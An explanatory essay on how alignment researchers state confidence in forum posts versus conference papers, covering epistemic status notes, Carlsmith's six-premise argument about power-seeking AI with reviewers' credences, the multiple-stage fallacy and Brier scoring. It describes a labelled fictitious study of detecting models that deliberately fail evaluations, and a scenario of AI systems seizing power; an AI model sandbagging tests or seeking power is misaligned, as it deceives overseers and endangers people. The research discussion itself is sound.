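# Stating confidence in alignment research: forum posts and conference papers compared

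## What are the two kinds of writing being compared?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. It covers mathematical theory about goals and agents, experiments on existing language models, and arguments about how future systems might fail.

Alignment researchers publish in two kinds of place. One is a pair of linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (together, "the forum"), where an author can put up a post in minutes and readers vote and comment. The other is academic conferences and journals, which accept a paper only after other researchers have read it and advised on whether to publish it, a process called peer review. Many people write for both. Forum authors often state outright how sure they are of a claim, while readers of a conference paper mostly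 have to infer this from the experiments.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is the older of the two sites. According to its FAQ, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 on a group blog called Overcoming Bias, about how to reason well despite problems such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, in 2009. The site's official subject was human rationality, though he also hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI. This history probably explains much of how alignment researchers write there, since many readers came to the site to practise stating and revising their beliefs.

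Anyone may open a LessWrong account and write on almost any topic, but moderators read each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard. They list rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions. First-time writers may not submit any AI-generated text. Established writers may, but a 2026 policy requires them to put anything beyond light editing by a language model in a labelled block. The moderators defend the policy as a way to keep posts as testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised her, readers should be able to assume that it did. The same reasoning applies to statements of confidence, which are of little use to readers if nobody held that confidence.

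Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is a score called karma. An ordinary vote counts for one point, or two from a user who has 1,000 karma. A strong vote counts for one to sixteen points, according to a table that jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, helped write. Only users with 500,000 karma can give sixteen. The site orders recent posts by score and age. Moderators also pick about three posts a week for a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

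The moderators ask readers to upvote what they want to see more of, which is not quite the same as what they believe. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, but posts have only one score. A newcomer can infer from a high score that people with standing on the site found the post worth reading, but not whether they thought it was right.

The Alignment Forum came later and is much more selective. The LessWrong team opened a trial version in July 2018 because, according to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, a semi-private forum would best meet some of alignment researchers' needs. The team fully launched the site on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that most sciences face a tension between specialists, who want to talk to one another without explaining the basics each time, and newcomers, who need a public place to learn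 and prove themselves. His team addressed this by linking the two sites. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, where outsiders can comment, and members can promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Each site keeps its own karma. The new site also replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had run for two years.

The AI Alignment Forum launched with between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review, and its team gave the same range three years later. In its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team warned that even people who do very good alignment work for a living might not qualify, because it would usually offer membership only once several members were excited to see a person's work. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit directly. They get a decision within three days and, if rejected, at least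 one sentence of explanation. The piece appears on LessWrong before the decision and regardless of it.

The team sets a lower bar for ideas than for people. Its rule of thumb is that any thought a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The team surveyed 34 people it had invited to the trial, asking them to rate on a five-point scale how often they would like to see different kinds of content. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, nearly as high as new theory (4.4) and new machine-learning work (4.2).

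In the launch FAQ of the AI Alignment Forum, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. With the internet, they thought a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and so help the field develop good standards. In the 2021 version, they named the features they had in mind: immediate publication, ratings from many readers, and links that make work easy to share.

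Their claim about speed is hard to dispute. The claim about comprehensiveness depends on whether qualified readers comment. By 2021 the Alignment Forum had roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments per post. That is close to the number of reviews a conference paper gets, but a comment may be a single line, nobody assigns commenters to posts, and many posts may have drawn no comments. The founders of the Alignment journal, a peer-reviewed journal in preparation, complain that online feedback is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They are making the case for a competitor and offer no counts, but uneven feedback is what one would expect when readers choose what to read.

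### arXiv, the conferences and peer review

Many machine-learning papers reach readers through arXiv before any venue has accepted them. arXiv is a free online archive whose moderators check that submissions are on topic and scholarly in form but do not peer-review them, so it is not a venue in the sense above. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review or without it. Someone who finds a paper on arXiv can't tell from that alone whether any reviewer has read it.

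Conferences are the most important place to publish in machine learning, whereas most sciences favor journals. The three best-known general conferences, each held once a year, are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The field also has journals, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which take papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) has invited presentations of 88 journal papers at its December meeting, held this year in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

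NeurIPS 2026 is a fair example of how review works. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that handles the process, and choose one of several tracks: main, evaluations and datasets, or position papers, which argue for a view. They cannot switch tracks afterwards or enter the same paper in two. Review is double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. To protect this, NeurIPS tells authors in its formatting instructions to refer to their own published work in the third person.

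Reviewers then mark the submissions they would like to read, which is called bidding, and the organisers use the bids to help assign papers. Each reviewer writes a report and gives scores. The authors reply in a rebuttal and discuss the paper with the reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a group of submissions. For position papers, NeurIPS scheduled this discussion to begin on 27 July. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, senior area chairs look over the recommendations, and the program chairs are responsible for the final list. Authors were due to be told on 24 September, about twenty weeks after the deadline for full papers.

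The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* requires everyone involved in reviewing to keep the process confidential. If the organisers catch people colluding, for instance over which papers they bid to review, they remove them from the reviewing system and reject all their papers under consideration. Competition for places gives people a motive to cheat, since the main track accepted about a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions in 2025.

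An accepted paper therefore comes with some assurance that several people with relevant training read it and wrote down what they thought, though how much assurance is disputed. The founders of the Alignment journal describe the pool of conference reviewers as restricted, rushed and weakly motivated. They attribute this partly to all the papers arriving in one batch, which lets organisers recruit enough reviewers from among the submitting authors, but those reviewers may not want to read the papers they are assigned. The shared deadline gets reviews in on time but can also make them sloppy. Assignment still has one clear advantage over the forum, which is that even a dull-looking paper gets reports, whereas a dull-looking post may get no response.

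### Four forum conventions

Forum authors show how firmly they hold a view in four main ways. An epistemic status note is a short statement, usually at the top of a post, of how sure the author is and on what basis. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. Instead of calling something "extremely unlikely", a writer on LessWrong might give it a "1% chance or lower". *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux as a belief that, if a person changed it, would also greatly change their view of the matter in dispute. A published update is a public, dated statement in which an author changes a view or withdraws a claim, and gives reasons.

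### One invented finding, written twice

The following finding and its numbers are fictitious. Two researchers want to catch language models that deliberately give wrong answers on tests of their abilities. To get examples, they instruct three models to fail. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell deliberate errors from honest ones. The probe is right 91% of the time, while a second language model that sees only the answers is right 78% of the time.

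A forum post (invented) might open like this:

> Epistemic status: two of us worked on this for six weeks. I trust the numbers but am much less sure what they mean. I'd put 90% on another team landing within three points of our 91% if they rerun the code on the same models. I'd put 30% on the probe working for a model that learned to fail tests during training, rather than one we told to fail. My crux is whether the probe picks up an intention to answer wrongly or just the instruction in the prompt. We haven't run the control that would separate these. If the probe also fires when the model ignores the instruction, I'd drop the main claim. In March I wrote here that probes like this would be useless on topics they weren't trained on, but I was wrong, as ours lost only four points on such topics.

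A conference abstract (also invented) might put it this way:

> Language models that deliberately underperform on evaluations could conceal dangerous capabilities. Existing detection methods use only model outputs. We introduce a linear probe that identifies deliberate errors from internal activations. Across three open-weight models and five question-answering benchmarks, the probe reaches 91% accuracy (±1.2 over ten training runs), 13 points above the strongest output-based baseline, and loses only four points on unseen topics. Ablations locate the signal in the middle layers. Our results suggest that activation monitoring is a promising tool for trustworthy evaluation. We release code and data.

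Someone who reads only the post learns that the author doubts the result will carry over to the case that matters most in practice, where nobody has told the model to fail. They also learn which control is missing and what outcome would refute the claim. None of this is in the abstract, where the only hint about wider use is the word "promising", which one reader might take to mean an 80% chance and another 30%. The author's own estimate of 30% is only one person's opinion, but if somebody runs the test, the estimate can count for or against the author's track record.

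The abstract gives details that the post lacks and that another researcher would need to assess the work: the comparison with an existing method, the number of benchmarks, the spread across training runs and the place in the network where the signal appears. The post says "I trust the numbers", and its readers have to trust them too. The abstract also places the result among earlier methods, so an outsider can see what is new about it.

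These are the openings, and the full texts would differ less. The paper's methods section would have to describe the instruction to fail, from which a careful reader could work out the doubt about the prompt, and a good limitations section would state that doubt. The full post might well include the table of benchmarks.

Both samples also fit their type more neatly than most real writing does. Many forum posts have no epistemic status note. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Somebody explain the word epistemic to me* observed that these notes usually do not list probabilities. LessWrong's moderators describe to new users the habits they hope to maintain, but an author who ignores them can still publish. Many academic papers hedge carefully, some in the abstract itself, and the NeurIPS organisers explicitly invite work that analyses the limitations of existing methods. A team can also write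 both kinds, putting a preprint on arXiv and, on the same day, posting a forum summary that opens with the team's doubts.

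## What does an epistemic status note tell the reader?

The epistemic status note began on personal websites, where authors published without an editor or reviewer. In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explained why the site's texts carried short labels of belief. muflax did not want to delete old texts after every change of mind, but readers might think muflax still endorsed any that stayed up unmarked. Each label therefore described what muflax currently believed, and muflax could update it years after finishing the text. A note written only once, on the day of posting, doesn't show whether the author has since changed their mind, so someone who finds a confident post from 2019 has to guess whether its author still holds the view.

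Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong add a standard field for these notes, and a user called quanticle described in the comments how they had spread. The account starts with muflax, whose labels ran from "strongly believed" through "partially believed" to "not believed", with others such as "fiction" and "log" for texts that made no real claims. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his own site, borrowed the system and added finer distinctions. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, adapted Gwern's version by replacing the fixed labels with free text. His notes ranged from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". Other writers in the community copied Alexander's version, which is the most familiar form on the forum.

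Gwern's version is the most exact of the three. *Belief*, a page on Issa Rice's website, reproduces his explanation. He kept the labels for logs, fiction and emotional writing, and for everything else chose one of eight words, from "certain" to "impossible". He adapted these words from Kesselman's list of probability terms, which, according to quanticle, comes from the vocabulary of American intelligence analysts. Gwern's *style guide* prescribes the same words for probabilities in the text itself. He recorded a page's completeness separately, so a finished essay could still be labelled "unlikely".

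Gwern wrote that a status word such as "unlikely" expressed how well supported an essay was, or how likely its overall ideas were to be right. These can differ. A careful essay may make the best case yet for a surprising hypothesis that is still more likely false than true. A hasty essay may offer almost no support for something obviously true. A reader who sees only "unlikely" can't tell which meaning Gwern intended.

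Nobody seems to have published a count of forum posts with epistemic status notes, so it is unknown whether the notes are becoming more or less common.

### Five things a note can report

Authors put many kinds of information under the heading "epistemic status". Pattern, another commenter on Raemon's proposal, found notes about the author's knowledge of the subject, legal disclaimers, warnings about politics or difficult mathematics, and instructions for reading. Five kinds of information help the reader decide whether to believe the post: the author's confidence in the main claim, the effort behind it, the kind of evidence, any outside review, and how much reputation the author is willing to stake.

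Confidence and evidence are the easiest to confuse. Suppose an author writes "Epistemic status: this is in the textbooks." This is a good status, but it describes the evidence for the claim without giving a probability. A reader who thinks textbook claims hold up 99% of the time in classical mechanics and 70% of the time in nutrition will trust a mechanics claim more than a nutrition claim with the same note. Two readers may also trust the same textbook to different degrees. The author may half doubt the claim and be reporting only where it comes from.

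Conversely, a probability doesn't show what it is based on. Suppose three researchers each put 90% on a claim, but the second believes it because the first does, and the third because the other two do. A fourth who sees only the probabilities may count them as three pieces of evidence. If the first then becomes more confident on hearing that everyone agrees, the whole group's confidence still rests on one person's judgement. If the second and third had written "I haven't looked into this myself, but people I trust believe it", the fourth could count the evidence once. For this purpose, a note on evidence is more useful than a probability alone.

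Effort is a weaker guide. An author who has read for forty hours is less likely to make a careless mistake, but may have read the wrong literature. The value of review depends on who the reviewers were. Readers learn little from hearing that three friends agreed if those friends already shared the author's view, but they learn more if one of them was a known critic.

How much reputation an author stakes on an idea is separate from how confident they are in it, because the stake concerns what happens if they are wrong. An author may be fairly sure of an idea without wanting to be known for it, or quite unsure and still willing to be judged on it. A high stake gives the author a reason to check the idea, but only if readers will remember it. With a low stake ("just thinking aloud"), the author is mostly asking readers not to hold the post against them, which gives readers no information about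 whether the idea is true.

### What some actual notes let a reader do

The following notes come from outside alignment research, but they show well how much the form can vary.

Devon Zuegel's blog post in favour of the practice, *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), began with this note: "High confidence about my own experience, mid-high confidence that it generalizes to others'." The note separates two claims, so a reader can accept Zuegel's account of her own writing and object only to the generalization. She added a line on effort, saying she had dictated a draft and read it over once. This excuses loose wording but has little bearing on whether she is right.

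A junior consultant who wrote about information security described their experience without giving an overall degree of confidence. They had spent one year at a large firm, worked on five projects for five different clients, and received supportive feedback from a handful of other consultants. This is probably the most useful of the notes here. A reader with ten years in the industry can see that their own evidence is better and that they should comment, while an outsider can see that all five projects came through one employer, so the findings may describe only that employer. An alignment researcher could do the same by writing that an effect appeared in three models, all from one company.

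A third author warned, "I removed most weasel words for clarity, but that doesn't mean I'm very confident." Readers should therefore discount every flat assertion in the post, but they can't tell by how much, or whether some assertions deserve no discount.

A fourth, arguing for a vegan or vegetarian diet, admitted to "highly motivated reasoning". This lets a reader look for opposing evidence that the author may have left out. But the admission doesn't supply that evidence, and an author who knows their reasoning is biased can correct it more easily than most readers can.

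### Muehlhauser's "Reasoning Transparency"

A fuller version of the same idea came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has to act on more research than its staff can check. In "Reasoning Transparency", Muehlhauser (2017) started from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" He thought scientific papers had many practices that help answer it, such as methods sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements. But he also thought that many papers say little about how confident their authors are in each claim, and that some cite whole books without a page number.

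His main advice was to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most to the conclusions, and say how confident the writer is in each major claim and what supports it. The last piece of advice differs most from the usual status note, which covers a whole post.

Muehlhauser usually expressed his confidence with words like "likely" or "plausible" and gave probabilities only for claims that deserved the extra work. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he added that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews meeting certain criteria, a claim readers could check by searching for others.

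Muehlhauser listed about eighteen kinds of support a claim might have. Several combine how closely the writer read some studies with how able the writer felt to judge them, since a careful reading by someone outside the field and a quick skim by an expert can go wrong in different ways. Others include expert opinion, a simple argument that seems robust, a vague impression from conversations, and a source the writer can no longer remember but thought trustworthy at the time. Most of these would be embarrassing to cite in a journal article, but Muehlhauser argues that people rely on them anyway and that readers are better off knowing. In the insomnia report, he introduced one claim about a sleep-measuring device with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he thought would rarely appear in a scientific paper.

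His report on consciousness shows how this can keep readers from mistaking assumptions for findings. He finished it more convinced of four philosophical assumptions than when he began, so he stated that he had held all four before starting, and that his increased conviction might come from good arguments or from ordinary confirmation bias.

All of this takes time. Muehlhauser's most thorough example was a review of a malaria charity by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with 125 endnotes and a source or stated basis for nearly every substantive claim. He said that this much effort wouldn't be worthwhile for most analysts. He also admitted that one of his earlier reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, didn't make clear that randomised trials had played the largest part in his conclusion. If Muehlhauser sometimes fell short of his own guidance, one shouldn't expect a researcher posting in their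 spare time to follow all of it. A two-line note takes much less time, which is probably why this lesser version caught on.

### Do the notes help?

Zuegel's post gives the clearest example of a note leading someone to publish work that would otherwise have stayed private. She had written a well-researched piece arguing that totalitarian government might make sense for very small states. She could argue the opposite just as well, and her intuition favoured the opposite, so she left the piece in a folder for years. When a friend asked about it, she was happy to discuss the idea because she could say how unsure she was, and she then realised she could do the same in print. She calls the practice a hack for publishing "half-baked ideas", and says she adopted it for this reason before she noticed any benefit to readers.

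Notes may also help authors think. Raemon mentioned a post by Sarah Constantin, a writer in the same community, that some readers criticised for sounding surer than she was. She had answered that she found it harder to think while checking that every phrase was modest enough. Raemon concluded that an author could write boldly and state the doubt separately. But Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that he worked out what he believed by looking for words of the right strength, and that writers should address their uncertainty in the body of the text.

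An epistemic status note is supposed to direct readers' scrutiny to where it is most needed. Zuegel argues that if readers can follow the steps to a conclusion, any disagreement is more likely to be about one of those steps. This seems right for notes like the consultant's, which expose a weak point, but doubtful for "pretty confident". Readers may also forget a caution at the top of a long, assertive post, while the author feels that the caution has been dealt with. All of this evidence comes from people's reports about themselves. An obvious test would be to show two groups the same post, one with the note and one without, and ask both how far they believed it, but nobody seems to have done this.

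**Free text is hard to interpret.** quanticle complained that most notes had become a place for authors to show "how witty and subversive they are", and usually skipped them. The LessWrong post *Epistemic status: poetry* consists of parodies that closely resemble real notes, such as "this post would've been a peer-reviewed paper if I had any intellectual peers." Said Achmiz, who had been reading LessWrong's authors since before the site existed, wrote that even he often lacked the shared background to understand the notes. He thought this was fine for a group that wanted to be insular, but bad for one that hoped to contribute to a public conversation.

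Adam Zerner defended free text, arguing that most people can infer from even the single word "Casual" that the author did little research and isn't very sure. Raemon proposed a compromise in which authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", or leave the field empty, and could add a comment. Vladimir Nesov objected that a menu loses nuance and forces authors to choose among options that are all slightly wrong. quanticle answered that although writers lose nuance, readers benefit because fixed labels make posts comparable and would let software filter them.

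Both seem partly right, because they are thinking of different things a note can contain. A short common scale is better than a clever phrase for stating degree of confidence. But a choice of three labels could not have conveyed what the consultant reported about evidence, which was the useful part. A common scale also requires people to mean the same thing by its labels. When another commenter asked Raemon whether he had tried his scale on a sample of existing posts, he said he hadn't.

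**Authors can use notes to excuse careless work.** An author who has written "low effort" at the top may feel free to leave the checking to others. Rice replies in *Belief* that many authors would publish nothing if they couldn't attach a note, and even a poor post occasionally contains something valuable. Qualifying every claim instead would be much more work for them.

This answers the objection for pieces like Zuegel's on Singapore, which she wrote carefully but still doubted. It doesn't answer it for an author who would otherwise have spent another day on the post, because a note is a better excuse for publishing a strange idea than for publishing an unchecked fact. Zuegel says openly that stating her effort lets her publish less polished work. This saves the author time but leaves some of the work to readers. On a site where a badly reasoned post can mislead hundreds of people, an hour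 of the author's checking may save readers far more than an hour in total.

**One header cannot cover claims of unequal strength.** This matters particularly in alignment research, where a single post may report an experiment, explain the result, and make a forecast about future systems. An author might be nearly certain of the result but have little confidence in the forecast. "Moderately confident" would understate the author's confidence in the result and overstate it in the forecast. Sharing a label with the experiment could also make the forecast seem more credible.

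The objection is a strong one against careless headers, but it does little to undermine the convention itself, because an author can easily name the claims separately in the note, as Zuegel did, or put a short note at the start of each section. Muehlhauser goes further and marks each major claim. Raemon mentioned that the LessWrong team was also considering a feature that would let authors and readers attach numerical credences to individual claims.

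### Machine-written text

Readers can now be less sure that a note reports its author's actual confidence, because a language model may have written it. A model can produce "I'm fairly sure, but haven't checked the second step" as easily as any other sentence, and the person who posts it may never have thought about that step.

In their 2026 policy on machine-written text, the LessWrong moderators imagined a reader asking why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author having to reply that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. The moderators also worried about editing, because a model that rephrases a draft often adds qualifiers or swaps words in ways that change how strong a claim is, and authors tend not to notice. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2025) gives some support for this worry. In tests on controlled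 stories, language models' use of expressions of certainty and doubt was limited and not robust. Newer models may well choose these expressions better, but their choices still wouldn't show what the author believes.

The policy draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues that readers care mainly about the thinking behind words, and that machine text as of 2025 had none. The moderators don't rely on the second claim, because it is enough for their purposes that the named author didn't produce the text.

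LessWrong's earlier policy asked authors to vouch for everything and to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of machine-assisted text. The moderators admit that they enforced it very inconsistently on established users. Under the 2026 policy, machine-written text must go in a labelled block even if a person has edited it. Software scans posts for unlabelled machine text and automatically rejects those that score too high, whoever the author is. Facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help need no label, provided the author wrote the words. In a good status note, the author could still disclose that a fact came from a model and wasn't checked, which a reader might like to know.

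Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work internally, objected that several of his widely read posts would seem to need the label. He suggested that authors instead declare that they stand by a text as fully as if they had written it themselves. One moderator thought Nanda's posts were fine if he wasn't afraid of being asked why he was so confident. Another moderator replied that he basically didn't trust people to make this judgement, and that many high-karma users were also getting it wrong.

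One author in the comments, for example, was two-thirds of the way through a long series, dictating posts and having a model clean up the transcripts, and had noticed no unintended changes. In a later LessWrong update, the author called the transcripts "basically useless" and reported rewriting everything by hand. The author blamed the dictation more than the model, but had still endorsed text that they rejected on rereading.

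The EA Forum (2026), a related site for people interested in effective altruism, used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI. According to its moderators, some people added disclosures they didn't need, while some low-effort machine-written posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. In July the moderators dropped the requirement and began labelling posts automatically using Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

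Those false disclosures were about AI use, which software can at least partly check, but no software can check whether authors are as sure as they say in an epistemic status note. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, people also reread what they wrote without AI and find that it isn't what they meant. LessWrong's rule makes it more likely that a person chose the words "fairly confident", but how much weight those words deserve depends on how often that person's confident claims have turned out to be true.

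## What do stated probabilities add, and how accurate have they been?

By stating a probability, an author tells readers how often they expect such forecasts to fail. If an author writes only that they are fairly confident and the forecast fails, readers can't tell how badly the author did. Authors can also give a probability for each step of an argument, so that readers who reject the conclusion can find the step they disagree with. Both uses depend on the probabilities being meaningful, and critics doubt that probabilities of human extinction are.

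### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example comes from Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the worry that people will build AI systems, lose control of them, and never get it back. He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises, each with a credence, and all concern the period up to 2070:

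1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).
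5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had (95%).

Every credence after the first is conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier premises are true. The 65% on premise 4 is therefore not Carlsmith's probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. It is his probability that they will, given that people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. To get the probability of the whole chain, he multiplied:

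0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The running product is 21% after three premises and about 14% after four.

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable and subjective. With low and high estimates for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He also noted that he had discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

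In May 2022 he added a note saying his total had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he now expected APS systems sooner, thought alignment was harder, or had less faith in society's response.

### What the reviewers' numbers show

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report and published twelve of them, most with the reviewer's own credence for each premise. It later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to give nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The table gives the superforecasters' median credences and the individual credences of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer.

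| | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. Great damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
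| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

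The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, put the total probability below 0.001%. Nate Soares of MIRI merged several premises and estimated it at more than 77%.

Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%, but publishing only that figure would have hidden how much they disagreed. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but that great damage was nearly certain if people deployed badly aligned ones. The engineer was confident that the systems would arrive and would be hard to align, but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage got that far. If APS systems appeared next year, Wallace would have to become much more worried, while the engineer would have less reason to, having already expected them.

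Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. The two gave identical credences for premises 2, 3 and 4, so they could skip incentives and alignment difficulty when discussing why their totals differ. Carlsmith's credence is 2.6 times Aschenbrenner's on timelines, twice his on loss of power and 1.9 times his on catastrophe, and these factors multiply to about ten. Thorstad's total is lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of more than 200,000. Nearly all of that difference comes from premises 3 and 5, where his credences are lower by factors of 400 and 80. He was slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith on timelines and on the final premise.

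The superforecasters' medians divide the argument in half. Multiplied together, their first three come to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, while their last three come to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They found it easier than he did to believe that people would build powerful systems that are hard to align, but much harder to believe that this would end in disaster. (The product of all six medians is 0.2% and not the 1% in the table, but medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median total.)

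Carlsmith gave premise 6 a probability of 95% and said that he hadn't thought about it very much. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than ours. The superforecasters gave it 40%. Someone who read only the report's prose could easily have passed over this premise as a formality.

The comparison assumes that everyone read the premises in the same way, which they probably didn't. Carlsmith admitted that his wording was too loose for a prediction market, and the computer scientist may have misread premise 6. The numbers also don't include the reasons behind them, and finding where people disagree is only useful if they can then discuss why. Carlsmith said that the superforecasters' figures had not changed his view much, partly because he didn't find their written reasons persuasive.

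### Does multiplying many stages push the total down?

Some reviewers objected to the method as well as the inputs. Listing enough things that must happen first, and giving each a moderate probability, can make almost any claim look unlikely. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most an even chance of passing each of the last two, even if he had passed the first four. But if Trump had passed four stages, he would have been a stronger candidate than Silver's model assumed, so his chances at the last two should have been higher.

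The mistake here is failing to condition properly on the earlier stages. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's further point that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages happened find it hard to change their minds enough about something they have only imagined. People may also avoid giving high probabilities. If six conditional probabilities should each be 90%, their product is 53%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% each time gets 26%, about half the correct figure, without making a large mistake at any stage.

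Another complaint is that the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith agreed, so he described his overall estimate as a lower bound. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, accepted that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. He thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, so an argument broken into stages should have been an argument for survival.

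Two reviewers' totals suggest that the bias may be real. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he was a little surprised that his credences came to 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of stages might have lowered his answer, and Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this too. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his actual view and cited the multiple-stage problem as a reason for the difference. According to the same post, the superforecasters' survey included a question about whether the product of their credences differed much from the probability they would otherwise have given.

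Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that an author who states fewer premises may just be hiding steps. He adds that a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this was weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which an author lists six independent routes to disaster, gives each a modest-looking 10%, and gets a total of 47%.

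The multiplication follows from probability theory, so the objection must be to the estimates people multiply. That objection seems fairly strong here, since Garfinkel's direct guess was several times his product. The simplest remedy is Kokotajlo's, which is to give both the product and a direct estimate and explain the gap. One could also test for the bias by asking one group for the total probability and another for the probability of each stage, using questions that resolve within a year or two.

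### How to score a probability

Nobody can score Carlsmith's 5% yet, but forecasts with known outcomes are easy to score. The most common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

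The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event really has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score works out as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is luck, which the forecaster can't affect. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to report one's actual credence. One weakness is that calling a one-in-a-million risk 1% adds only about 0.0001 to the average score, although the estimate is ten thousand times too high.

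The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish between cases. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% on most wet days and 5% on most dry ones is much more useful and gets a better score.

The likelihood ratio compares two people's forecasts of the same event. It is the probability one person gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If Ann gave 60% to an event that happened and Bob gave 20%, the ratio is three to one in Ann's favour. Ratios for successive events can be multiplied together if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account.

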